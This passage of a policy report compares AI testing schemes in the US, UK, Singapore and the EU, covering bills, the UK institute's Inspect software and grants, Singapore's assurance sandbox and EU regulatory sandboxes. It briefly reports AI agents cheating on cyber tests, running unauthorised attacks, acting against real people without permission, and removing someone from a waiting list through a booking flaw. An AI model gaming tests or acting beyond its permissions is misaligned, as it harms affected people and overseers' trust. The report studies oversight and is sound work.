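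A working group of up to ten people would write the strategy. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department and NIST would each have a seat, and their officials would choose the other members from companies and universities "as [they] consider appropriate". The bill bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from serving, but it has no rule on conflicts of interest, so an employee of a company that sells AI to the government could serve. Since the group also identifies the first systems the standards should cover, a supplier could help decide whether its own product is examined. The Commerce Secretary must publish the strategy, which is one useful check.

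The timetable is tight. The departments have 180 days to sign their agreement, then 90 days to set up the group, which has a year to write the strategy:

180 + 90 + 365 = 635 days

The bill would give NIST two years from enactment to build testbeds that follow the strategy. If everyone else uses all the time allowed, NIST would have only 95 of those 730 days left. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1633 (119th) Bill Overview*.

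### Making tests compulsory

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the minimum fine for refusing at $1 million a day.

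A compulsory test prevents favouritism in admission, because every developer above the threshold must be tested. But the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes, so the Energy Department would have to examine every covered system with its existing staff. It would then have to decide whom to test first and how thoroughly, and companies could not withdraw if they thought it was treating them unfairly.

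The same commentary calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, even though it gives the Department no power to oversee developers beyond the programme. This prediction is plausible because the Department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year. Whether this counts against the bill depends on one's view of voluntary testing, which the developer with the most to hide can decline under the NIST center's agreements.

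In July 2026 Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced a smaller compulsory scheme in the House. Their ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department's laboratories test whether advanced models can produce sensitive nuclear information, get round safeguards or behave deceptively. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the bill would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to give the testers secure access and technical information.

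The Department's nuclear experts have already done such work with Anthropic by agreement, and the bill would extend it to Anthropic's largest rivals. The investment threshold is easy to check and spares small companies a heavy burden, but investment is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. A cheaply trained model with dangerous knowledge of physics would be exempt from testing, and the bill would give its developer no right to request it.

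### The House bill on the NIST center

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would also put the NIST center into law, and is more specific than S. 3952 about how companies can take part. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the center's director to establish a process for entering into voluntary testing agreements and to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the systems the center covers. Developers would then know roughly whether their models qualified, which they cannot know under the National Security Agency's classified threshold.

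The process is open to organisations with "a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a covered system, so independent testers could apply as well as developers. A start-up building its first advanced model might struggle to qualify, because it would have to demonstrate the ability before it had finished the model. The bill leaves the rest of the process, including any appeal, to the director.

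Publication is also optional, because the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The law would therefore permit the kind of long silence that the administration imposed on the center in 2026. Information from a company could become public only with the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would encourage companies to be frank, but they might also encourage companies to hand over damaging information early, since a state regulator would then have to prove that it had learned the same thing some other way.

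Both this bill and S. 3952 contain an exemption from freedom of information requests like the one OpenAI asked for in October 2025. This is weak evidence of the company's influence, because agencies often promise confidentiality to firms that share data voluntarily. The ban on regulatory use deserves more suspicion, because it protects companies from state and federal rules as well as from their competitors.

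The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Obernolte had proposed removing the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right number.

### Prospects

S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation. Its last recorded step was a "star print", a corrected reprint. The Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law. Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

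The testbed programme could also return as part of a larger bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of almost 270 pages that includes a similar programme and would authorise $100 million a year for the center. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. Supporters of the testbeds would have to accept that restriction too, although the two provisions don't depend on each other.

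*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, in November. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles S. 3952, could now become its chair. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles she published in October, which go well beyond the voluntary tests she co-sponsored in February. Under these principles, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and government and private testers would check the models continuously. A committee aide suggested that government experts would suit tests on biological and nuclear weapons, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

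Cantwell has not yet turned these principles into a bill, and the aide said that negotiations would settle the penalties, which could be civil or criminal. Rules on access would matter more in such a system than in S. 3952, because a company that cannot get a voluntary test loses some advice and perhaps some credibility, but a long queue for a mandatory test could keep its product off the market.

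## Free testing software and expert time from the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has no compulsory tests for frontier models, and its government had not announced any by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The government instead funds the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests models before release if their makers agree. The institute also gives away the software it uses for this work, so anyone can use the same tool as its testers, though without its staff or computing power.

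### How a test works in Inspect

The institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own frontier tests, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Inspect's open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the software.

VIPS's *Inspect AI* describes a test in Inspect as having three parts. The dataset is a list of samples, each pairing an input (usually a question) with a target (the right answer). The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and the scorer is the procedure for grading that answer.

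A small example in the AI Security Institute's documentation tests whether a model can follow who knows what in a story. In one sample, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry, and the model has to say where they were at the beginning. The target answer is "bathtub". In another, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The target answer is "pantry", because she moved it herself.

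Suppose a developer writes 100 such stories. The simplest solver passes each one to the model and collects the reply. In the story about the boots, the model replies that they were in the bathtub before Chloe moved them. A scorer that accepts only the single word "bathtub" marks this correct answer wrong. A scorer that looks for the word anywhere in the reply accepts it, but would also accept the wrong answer "in the pantry, not the bathtub". In the documentation's example, the scorer has a second model judge whether each reply agrees with the target.

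The grading model can make mistakes too. Say the tested model gets 80 of the 100 stories right, and the grading model rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The score is then:

(80 × 0.90) + (20 × 0.05) = 73

That is seven points too low. The developer can estimate the error by grading some of the replies by hand.

The choice of solver can change the score as well. The model might get 90 stories right instead of 80 if the developer tells it to reason step by step before answering. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same solver. An Inspect test is a computer program, so another laboratory can run it unchanged on its own model.

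### What the software has grown to include

In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a library of dozens of ready-made tests. The institute says it included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. The library is still growing, and the AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) came out on 23 November.

The institute has also released tools for running AI agents in isolated environments and for reading the records of what they did. Those records have become more important for catching cheating, which a scorer that looks only at the final answer could count as a success. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability.

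OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes Inspect as a way for researchers, safety organisations, governments and frontier developers to work together. It is hard to tell how many of them use it. An old Ecosyste.ms record lists 286 "forks", copies programmers made to change the code, but people can run the software without making one.

A small developer that uses the free software may still have to write its own tests, because those in a public library can end up in a model's training data. Running the tests also costs money. The institute found that agents do better when testers let them use more computing power, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A start-up with a small budget could run the same test as the institute, get a lower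 score for dangerous abilities, and wrongly conclude that its model is safe. The institute has since released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which should reduce the cost.

### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, several times the budget of the US center. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. The October 2026 Budget included a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

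Even so, its testers can examine only a few companies' models closely. They do so under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. As in the United States, a small company with a risky specialised model has no published criteria to meet.

Outside researchers have a clearer route, because the institute awards its grants by competition. For its first scheme, which aimed to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI failures, the institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Each project got up to £200,000. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits in any country, according to the institute's *Grants*.

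### The Alignment Project

The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment work the year before.

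Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere could apply. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set out five criteria:

- relevance to the project's aims
- feasibility within the time and budget
- originality
- practical use of the results
- the team's ability to deliver

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist, which would have meant sifting more than 100 applications a day. The sifting may have taken longer, since the institute planned to decide in November but announced the winners in February 2026.

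Each shortlisted team had four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped improve the proposal. Sponsors may well want the proposals they worked on to win, so a panel independent of the sponsors did the final assessment.

Winners received between £50,000 and £1 million, and could also get computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, though it may make one advance payment in exceptional cases. Waiting for the money is easier for a university than for an independent researcher.

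Some of the money comes from the companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the eventual £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that helps its products over research that might embarrass it. Nothing suggests that any company has done this, but the institute could settle the question by publishing each funder's criteria and scores.

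The institute could also explain how it handles conflicts of interest among its advisers. One winner was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the institute's advisory board. LawZero would be a plausible winner in any such competition, but the announcement does not mention whether Bengio took part in the decision.

In February the AI Security Institute said the next round would open in the summer. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

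### What joint testing changed

The institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They report the gaps to each model's developer, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it did. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

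Some evidence supports this. The companies' safety documents for several 2026 models listed vulnerabilities the institute had found. Its testers also needed several hours to find a general way round the safeguards in one generation of models, compared with minutes in the previous generation, a roughly 40-fold increase according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

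The institute cannot take all the credit for that increase, because the companies were working on their safeguards anyway, and nobody has compared them with similar companies the institute did not test. Every system it examined could still be bypassed with enough effort.

In April 2024 the British and American governments' institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* summarises the reports on their first two joint tests. OpenAI's o1 did about as well overall as an earlier OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead of other models in biological research but had weaker safeguards. In July 2026 the two institutes found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. They tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, when a fix could still reach every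 user. That is no longer possible once an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is released.

Testing before release helps less when there is little time for it. At a hearing in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify that the safeguards in the final version of GPT-5.5 worked. He added that the institute had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

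### Access that others can withdraw

The institute has no legal power to demand a model or to stop its release. Narayan told the committee that this mattered less than results. He said that no country outside the United States had early access by law, and that Britain was the only one of them with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited that access to the institute's skill, and argued that anyone proposing a legal duty should show that it would work better. He did not rule out legislation, and he called Britain's access "very tenuous".

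Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

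Earlier in September, before news of the request came out, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had written to MPs about its lack of access to Mythos 5.1. He said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that its "trusted relationships" still gave it access to a range of important models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In October the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models.

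A British law could not have prevented this. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not make them defy their own government. The US export-control directive of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The institute's British testers would therefore have lost access too, whatever Anthropic wanted. A legal duty would be more useful against a company that preferred not to be tested.

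### Ties to the companies

Many of the institute's leaders used to work for the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI and now also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As with the US center, banning former employees of these companies would leave few people who could do the work.

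A move in the other direction caused a dispute in 2026 at a different public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the Alignment Project alongside the institute. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic. Officials at first let him keep both roles, provided he stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. He resigned from ARIA four days after the job became public. In a letter to MPs, the science minister described stricter terms for the handover period, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked the government to publish its original assessment of the conflict of interest.

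The British government wants more from these companies than access for testers. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide a government biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in model credits, about three times the institute's annual funding, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Officials who depend on a company for this kind of support have a reason to be lenient with it.

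The institute's publications are the best evidence that it has not done so. In September 2026, seven months after it announced OpenAI's £5.6 million, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It had also disclosed in August that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Narayan told The Indian Express in a statement that the actions failed and the institute stopped them quickly. The institute later described how it had tightened security and what it still had to do.

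But the institute decides what to publish. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given early access to their latest models, Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many tests went unreported or whether some companies are treated more leniently.

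The institute also does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. This protects it a little, because it has no earlier approval to defend when a model turns out to be dangerous. It also means a developer cannot present a test as a government safety certificate, and a hospital or bank choosing a model has to interpret the findings for itself.

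Parliament could press the institute on what it leaves out, but MPs have had trouble getting a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that a July request went unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

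## Singapore's matching of AI developers with private testers

The American and British institutes test frontier models with their own staff. Singapore has a safety institute too, but its government also runs a scheme for companies that build such models into their products. The scheme introduces these companies to private firms that do the testing and may charge for it. The AI Verify Foundation manages the scheme. It is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for telecommunications and media.

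### From free software to introductions

IMDA began with tools that companies could use by themselves. Its AI Verify testing framework, released in 2022, lets a company assess its system against 11 principles, including fairness, safety and human oversight, according to Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*. In May 2024 the AI Verify Foundation added Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. The toolkit combines benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, with red teaming, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024).

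Anyone can run Moonshot, like Britain's Inspect, but a company still has to work out which tests suit its product. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," said Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris. In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that had an AI application in use or close to it ("deployers") with specialist testers. On 7 July 2025 they turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. No regulator has to supervise the tests, so it is not a regulatory sandbox despite its name.

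### Admission, pairing and payment

Companies can apply at any time to have an AI application tested. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* normally requires the application to use an LLM or a model that also handles images or sound, and the application must be in use or intended for use. Testers examine the whole application, so a frontier developer cannot use the scheme to have a model tested on its own.

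The test must also make a "net new contribution" to what the foundation and IMDA know. In July 2025 this could mean testing an AI agent, a new kind of risk or an industry that the pilot had not covered. The criterion suits a scheme meant to develop testing methods, but it could exclude a small retailer that badly needs a test of its ordinary chatbot. The foundation does not seem to apply the criterion very strictly, since the cases it presented in 2026 include a retailer's customer service chatbot.

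The foundation assesses each application and introduces the company to testers. The company negotiates with them and chooses one. The pair have three months to finish the test and write a case report, which the foundation publishes.

The foundation charges nothing for guidance or introductions. Testers set their own fees, and some have worked free of charge in the hope of winning a customer. The foundation has said it is working towards paying part of the deployer's bill, with preference for tests carried out in Singapore. Testing also takes staff time, and many of the pilot's tests took the deployer and tester 50 to 100 hours in total.

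In return, the deployer learns about its application's faults and gets some publicity. The results stay private between deployer and tester unless they agree to share them. Other Singapore regulators may ask to observe, but a participant can refuse.

### What the pilot found

The pilot brought together 17 deployers and 16 testers, about half based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). They came from about ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Twelve of the 17 applications were for a company's own staff, and most used an LLM to summarise documents or answer questions using them.

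Deciding what to test took much of the time. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common concern, followed by breaches of industry rules and offensive or harmful content. Some deployers started with a long list of known AI risks and narrowed it down. Others started by asking what would matter most to their users, which was often quicker but could require them to justify what they had left out.

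Even after choosing a risk, the two sides could disagree about what a score meant. A "faithfulness" score, for example, may measure whether the source document supports everything in a summary, or only whether the source contradicts none of it. If a summary describes a patient as a smoker and the medical record does not mention smoking, the summary fails on the first definition but passes on the second.

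Thirteen of the 17 participants struggled to find realistic test data. Existing benchmarks were of little use for checking answers drawn from a company's internal documents, and past records often needed new labels or had to have personal details removed. Many testers therefore created their own data. For Changi Airport's public chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and used a model to generate many questions they might ask.

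Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare faults. If an application fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts reveal at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test of 300 prompts has a 3% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. By the same calculation, 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. Guardrails AI's co-founder, however, wrote in the pilot report that about 10,000 prompts would catch such a fault with 99.99% confidence.

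In at least 13 of the 17 cases, testers used an LLM to grade the answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. PwC's Leigh Bates, whose firm sells such tools, warned that an LLM judge's reasoning is hard to audit and that the judge may favour answers from its own family of models, though PwC had not seen this happen. The risk also applies to Moonshot. In an example from the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the answers and the software converts the score into a grade from A to E. A company whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model would do well to choose a different judge or have people check a sample. Most of the pilot's testers checked their automated judges against human experts.

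### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had an LLM application that summarised colonoscopy and laboratory reports and recommended when the patient should have their next examination. The recommendation was supposed to follow American clinical guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the application.

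The hospital feared that the application would get facts wrong, such as the number of polyps, or depart from the guidelines. It also doubted the automatic score it had been using to rate the summaries. A general score may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe therefore tested the facts and the recommendation separately. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports with correct answers from its experts, and SoftServe wrote the guidelines as a computer program, so that it did not need an LLM to judge the answers. It designed five tests:

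| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| A | Whether the eight facts the application extracted match the experts' facts |
| B | Whether its recommendation matches the experts' recommendation |
| C | Whether its facts are consistent with one another |
| D | Whether its recommendation is consistent with the guidelines |
| E | Whether the experts' own answers are consistent |

The scores are confidential, but the case report describes some of the results. Sometimes the application made the right recommendation based on a wrong fact. This can happen when two findings each call for the same follow-up interval, so the application can miss one and still recommend the right interval. A test that checked only the final answer would not have detected the error, and the same error could harm a patient who had only the missed finding.

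The tests also had faults. SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases. No one ran test E during the pilot, so errors in the experts' answers could have counted against the application. The sample was also small, and SoftServe suggested that measuring real-world accuracy would take 1,000 reports.

The exercise took about 30 hours and gave the hospital a clearer idea of what to fix. Patients and other hospitals can learn from the method, but they cannot tell from the report how often the application was wrong.

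### Results and guidance in 2026

The foundation reported that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026 (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). The total probably includes the 17 tested in the pilot, because the foundation presented 13 new cases that month. If so, the Sandbox completed fewer tests in its first ten months than the pilot did in about three.

The new cases include a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives children emotional support and a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro tested the legal tool and describes the work in *Grounding Legal Research*. General-purpose methods of generating test data can miss that a newer judgment has replaced an older one, and a small change in the wording of a legal question can change the correct answer. This supports the pilot's finding about test data, but Resaro published no scores either.

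In January 2026 IMDA issued a voluntary Starter Kit for testing LLM applications, drawing on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that was booking a gym class and used a flaw in the booking system to remove somebody else from the waiting list. Logs can reveal this kind of harm. The pilot had already recommended checking the steps inside an application, but only three of its 17 applications used an LLM to direct an agent's work.

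### Whether a test helps with the law

Singapore's general AI guidance is voluntary, so developers have no duty under it that passing a test could fulfil. The foundation says that the Sandbox does not provide regulatory approval, and that regulators are not expected to offer certainty even if they take part.

Other laws still apply to AI applications, and a test can produce evidence about whether an application complies with them. Standard Chartered, a bank, was concerned that its tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients might break rules on investment advice. MIND Interview, which makes software for screening job candidates, had its tester compare outcomes by sex and race because many countries have laws against biased recruitment. A regulator or court could consider this evidence, but the scheme does not require it to.

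The tests may become more useful to companies if formal standards follow. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told a conference in July 2025 that she hoped companies would help create "soft" standards as a basis for formal ones. In April 2026 the government agency Enterprise Singapore described a proposed international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. If customers or regulators adopt it, companies that took part early will already know the methods, and some will have helped shape them.

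### Independence

Technology companies have had a formal role in the foundation since it began in 2023. Its seven "premier members" were IMDA, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company linked to the state investor Temasek. They were to guide its strategy and the development of AI Verify, according to TechNode Global. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies consulted on the October 2026 kit for agents.

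Several of these companies sell models, which the scheme does not test directly because it covers only applications. There is no sign that the companies asked for this limit. It has a good reason, since other bodies, including Singapore's own safety institute, already test models, while few had tested the products built on them.

The testers are in a more awkward position because the company whose product they examine chooses them and may pay them. The foundation advertises the Sandbox to testers as a way to meet potential customers. A tester that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, as do the auditors that American AI companies choose under the White House accord. Some pairs also had earlier ties. The foundation's report on a pilot test for HTX, a Singapore government technology agency, describes the tester, Knovel Engineering, as HTX's industry partner.

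Deployers currently gain little from a lenient tester. They get no certificate and do not have to publish their scores, so a lenient test mostly leaves them with faults they do not know about. That would change if customers or regulators began to demand a good result.

Deployers can also change testers. Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude took part in both the pilot and the 2026 group, and each used a different tester the second time. Switching makes a tester less dependent on any one deployer, though it could also let a company look for a less strict tester.

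Moonshot's open code lets outsiders look for bias in the foundation's own tests. It helps less in judging the private testers, because ten of them used their own proprietary platforms in the pilot and some did not want to reveal much about their methods. The case reports describe each test's design but leave out the scores, so readers cannot compare testers by how many faults they find. The foundation could learn more by having two testers assess the same application separately, and it could publish how far their findings agreed without naming the deployer.

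The foundation has instead begun to accredit testers, starting on 14 October 2026 with five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation is free, lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, said in The Straits Times (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026) that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system.

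All five had been testers in the pilot, and four of them carried out nine of the 13 tests presented in May. They may be the most capable firms, but the criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* include a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore, and the foundation's own schemes are a good way to build that record. Accredited firms may also get further introductions to customers. Their advantage is limited because unaccredited firms can still sell tests and Ng has encouraged more experienced firms to apply. It would grow if buyers began to require accreditation.

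The foundation wants Singapore's testing industry to grow, but it also decides which firms are good enough to join that industry, and these aims could conflict. The published criteria do not cover how the foundation would handle a complaint that an accredited firm had missed a serious fault.

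## The EU's regulatory sandboxes and testing facilities

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, where officials supervise a company while it develops an AI system. If the company follows their guidance in good faith, the officials may not fine it for breaking the Act. Singapore's scheme, by contrast, involves no regulator and gives companies that complete it no legal protection. The EU and its member states also pay for four networks of test sites, where companies can try out AI products in realistic conditions.

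### The legal bargain

The Act requires companies to complete a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" system, such as AI used in medical devices, recruitment or critical infrastructure. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. Some products also need a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body. Companies can find it hard to tell how much evidence is enough, because the technical standards that should explain this are late. EU lawmakers cited the delay when they amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

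Article 57 lets companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision for a limited time. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance during the work. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities and results, which the company can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million, according to Infobae's *Once empresas someten sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains that companies in a sandbox must still compensate anyone their experiments harm, but are safe from fines under the Act if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority therefore takes on some of the risk that it has misread the law.

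Data protection law normally restricts companies from reusing personal data collected for another purpose. Under Article 59, a company in a sandbox may reuse such data to develop a system that serves the public interest. The data must be necessary for the project, and the company must keep them secure, not share them outside the sandbox, and delete them afterwards.

Articles 60 and 61 let companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions without entering a sandbox. Companies need an approved plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. A test can normally last no more than six months. This route suits a company that already understands its legal duties, because it lacks a sandbox's guidance and protection from fines.

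### One company's path through a sandbox

A hypothetical company with 20 employees has built software that flags possibly cancerous moles in photographs for doctors. Most of the training photographs are of light skin, and the company does not know what evidence the Act requires to show that the software also works on dark skin.

To apply to its national sandbox, the company has to show that the software is not yet on sale, or has changed substantially since it went on sale, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek report on the EU's detailed rules. The authority has three months to decide, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. If it accepts the company, the two agree on a plan covering the project's aims, the safeguards and the help the authority will give. The data protection authority also takes part because the project uses patients' photographs, and the medical device regulator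 may too.

Under the sandbox's data rules, the company trains its software on 30,000 photographs that a hospital took while treating patients. It measures errors separately for each skin tone and finds that the software misses 4% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin. The authority advises the company to collect more photographs of dark skin and to warn doctors about the difference until it narrows. If officials later conclude that the Act required more than a warning, they cannot fine the company for having followed their advice, though it may have to redo the work.

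Two clinics then try the software on patients who have agreed to take part. Doctors still examine every mole themselves, so they can catch and treat cancers the software misses. If the trial reveals a serious danger that the company cannot remove, the authority must suspend the trial. If the software leads a doctor to overlook a cancer, the patient can claim damages from the company under ordinary law.

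After leaving the sandbox, the company takes its exit report to a notified body. The European Commission's implementing regulation of 10 November 2026 covers how notified bodies should treat these reports. According to its recitals, in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), they should take exit reports "positively" into account and speed up their assessments "to a reasonable extent". But the report does not create a presumption that the software complies or give the company permission to sell it, and the notified body may still refuse a certificate.

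### Who gets in

Article 58 requires sandboxes to give "broad and equal access" and to keep up with demand. EU law gives priority to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, if they meet the admission criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. They get free access, though authorities may recover exceptional costs. Other participants may have to pay the actual cost of their supervision. According to newmoney, companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU who takes legal responsibility for their compliance.

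Equal access is compatible with priority for small companies only if "equal" means that everyone may apply under the same criteria. If 15 small companies and five large ones qualify for 12 places, an authority that applies the priority strictly will admit no large companies. The usual justification for the priority is that large companies can afford their own lawyers and laboratories. But a large company's system may affect many more people, so the public might gain more from having officials supervise its development.

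The implementing regulation tells authorities what to consider when they choose:

- the legal or practical difficulty that the project raises
- how much the authority and the wider industry would learn from it
- its benefit to the public and to EU policy, including competitiveness
- how innovative the system is
- how far the company has developed its proposal.

Authorities may add criteria of their own if these are reasonable, proportionate and justified. They may also concentrate on particular industries for a time.

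A rejected applicant can appeal. It has the right to a hearing, to see its file and to learn the reasons for the decision. None of the American programmes described earlier offers as much. If an EU authority could not explain its choices, as happened with the American proving grounds, it would probably lose an appeal.

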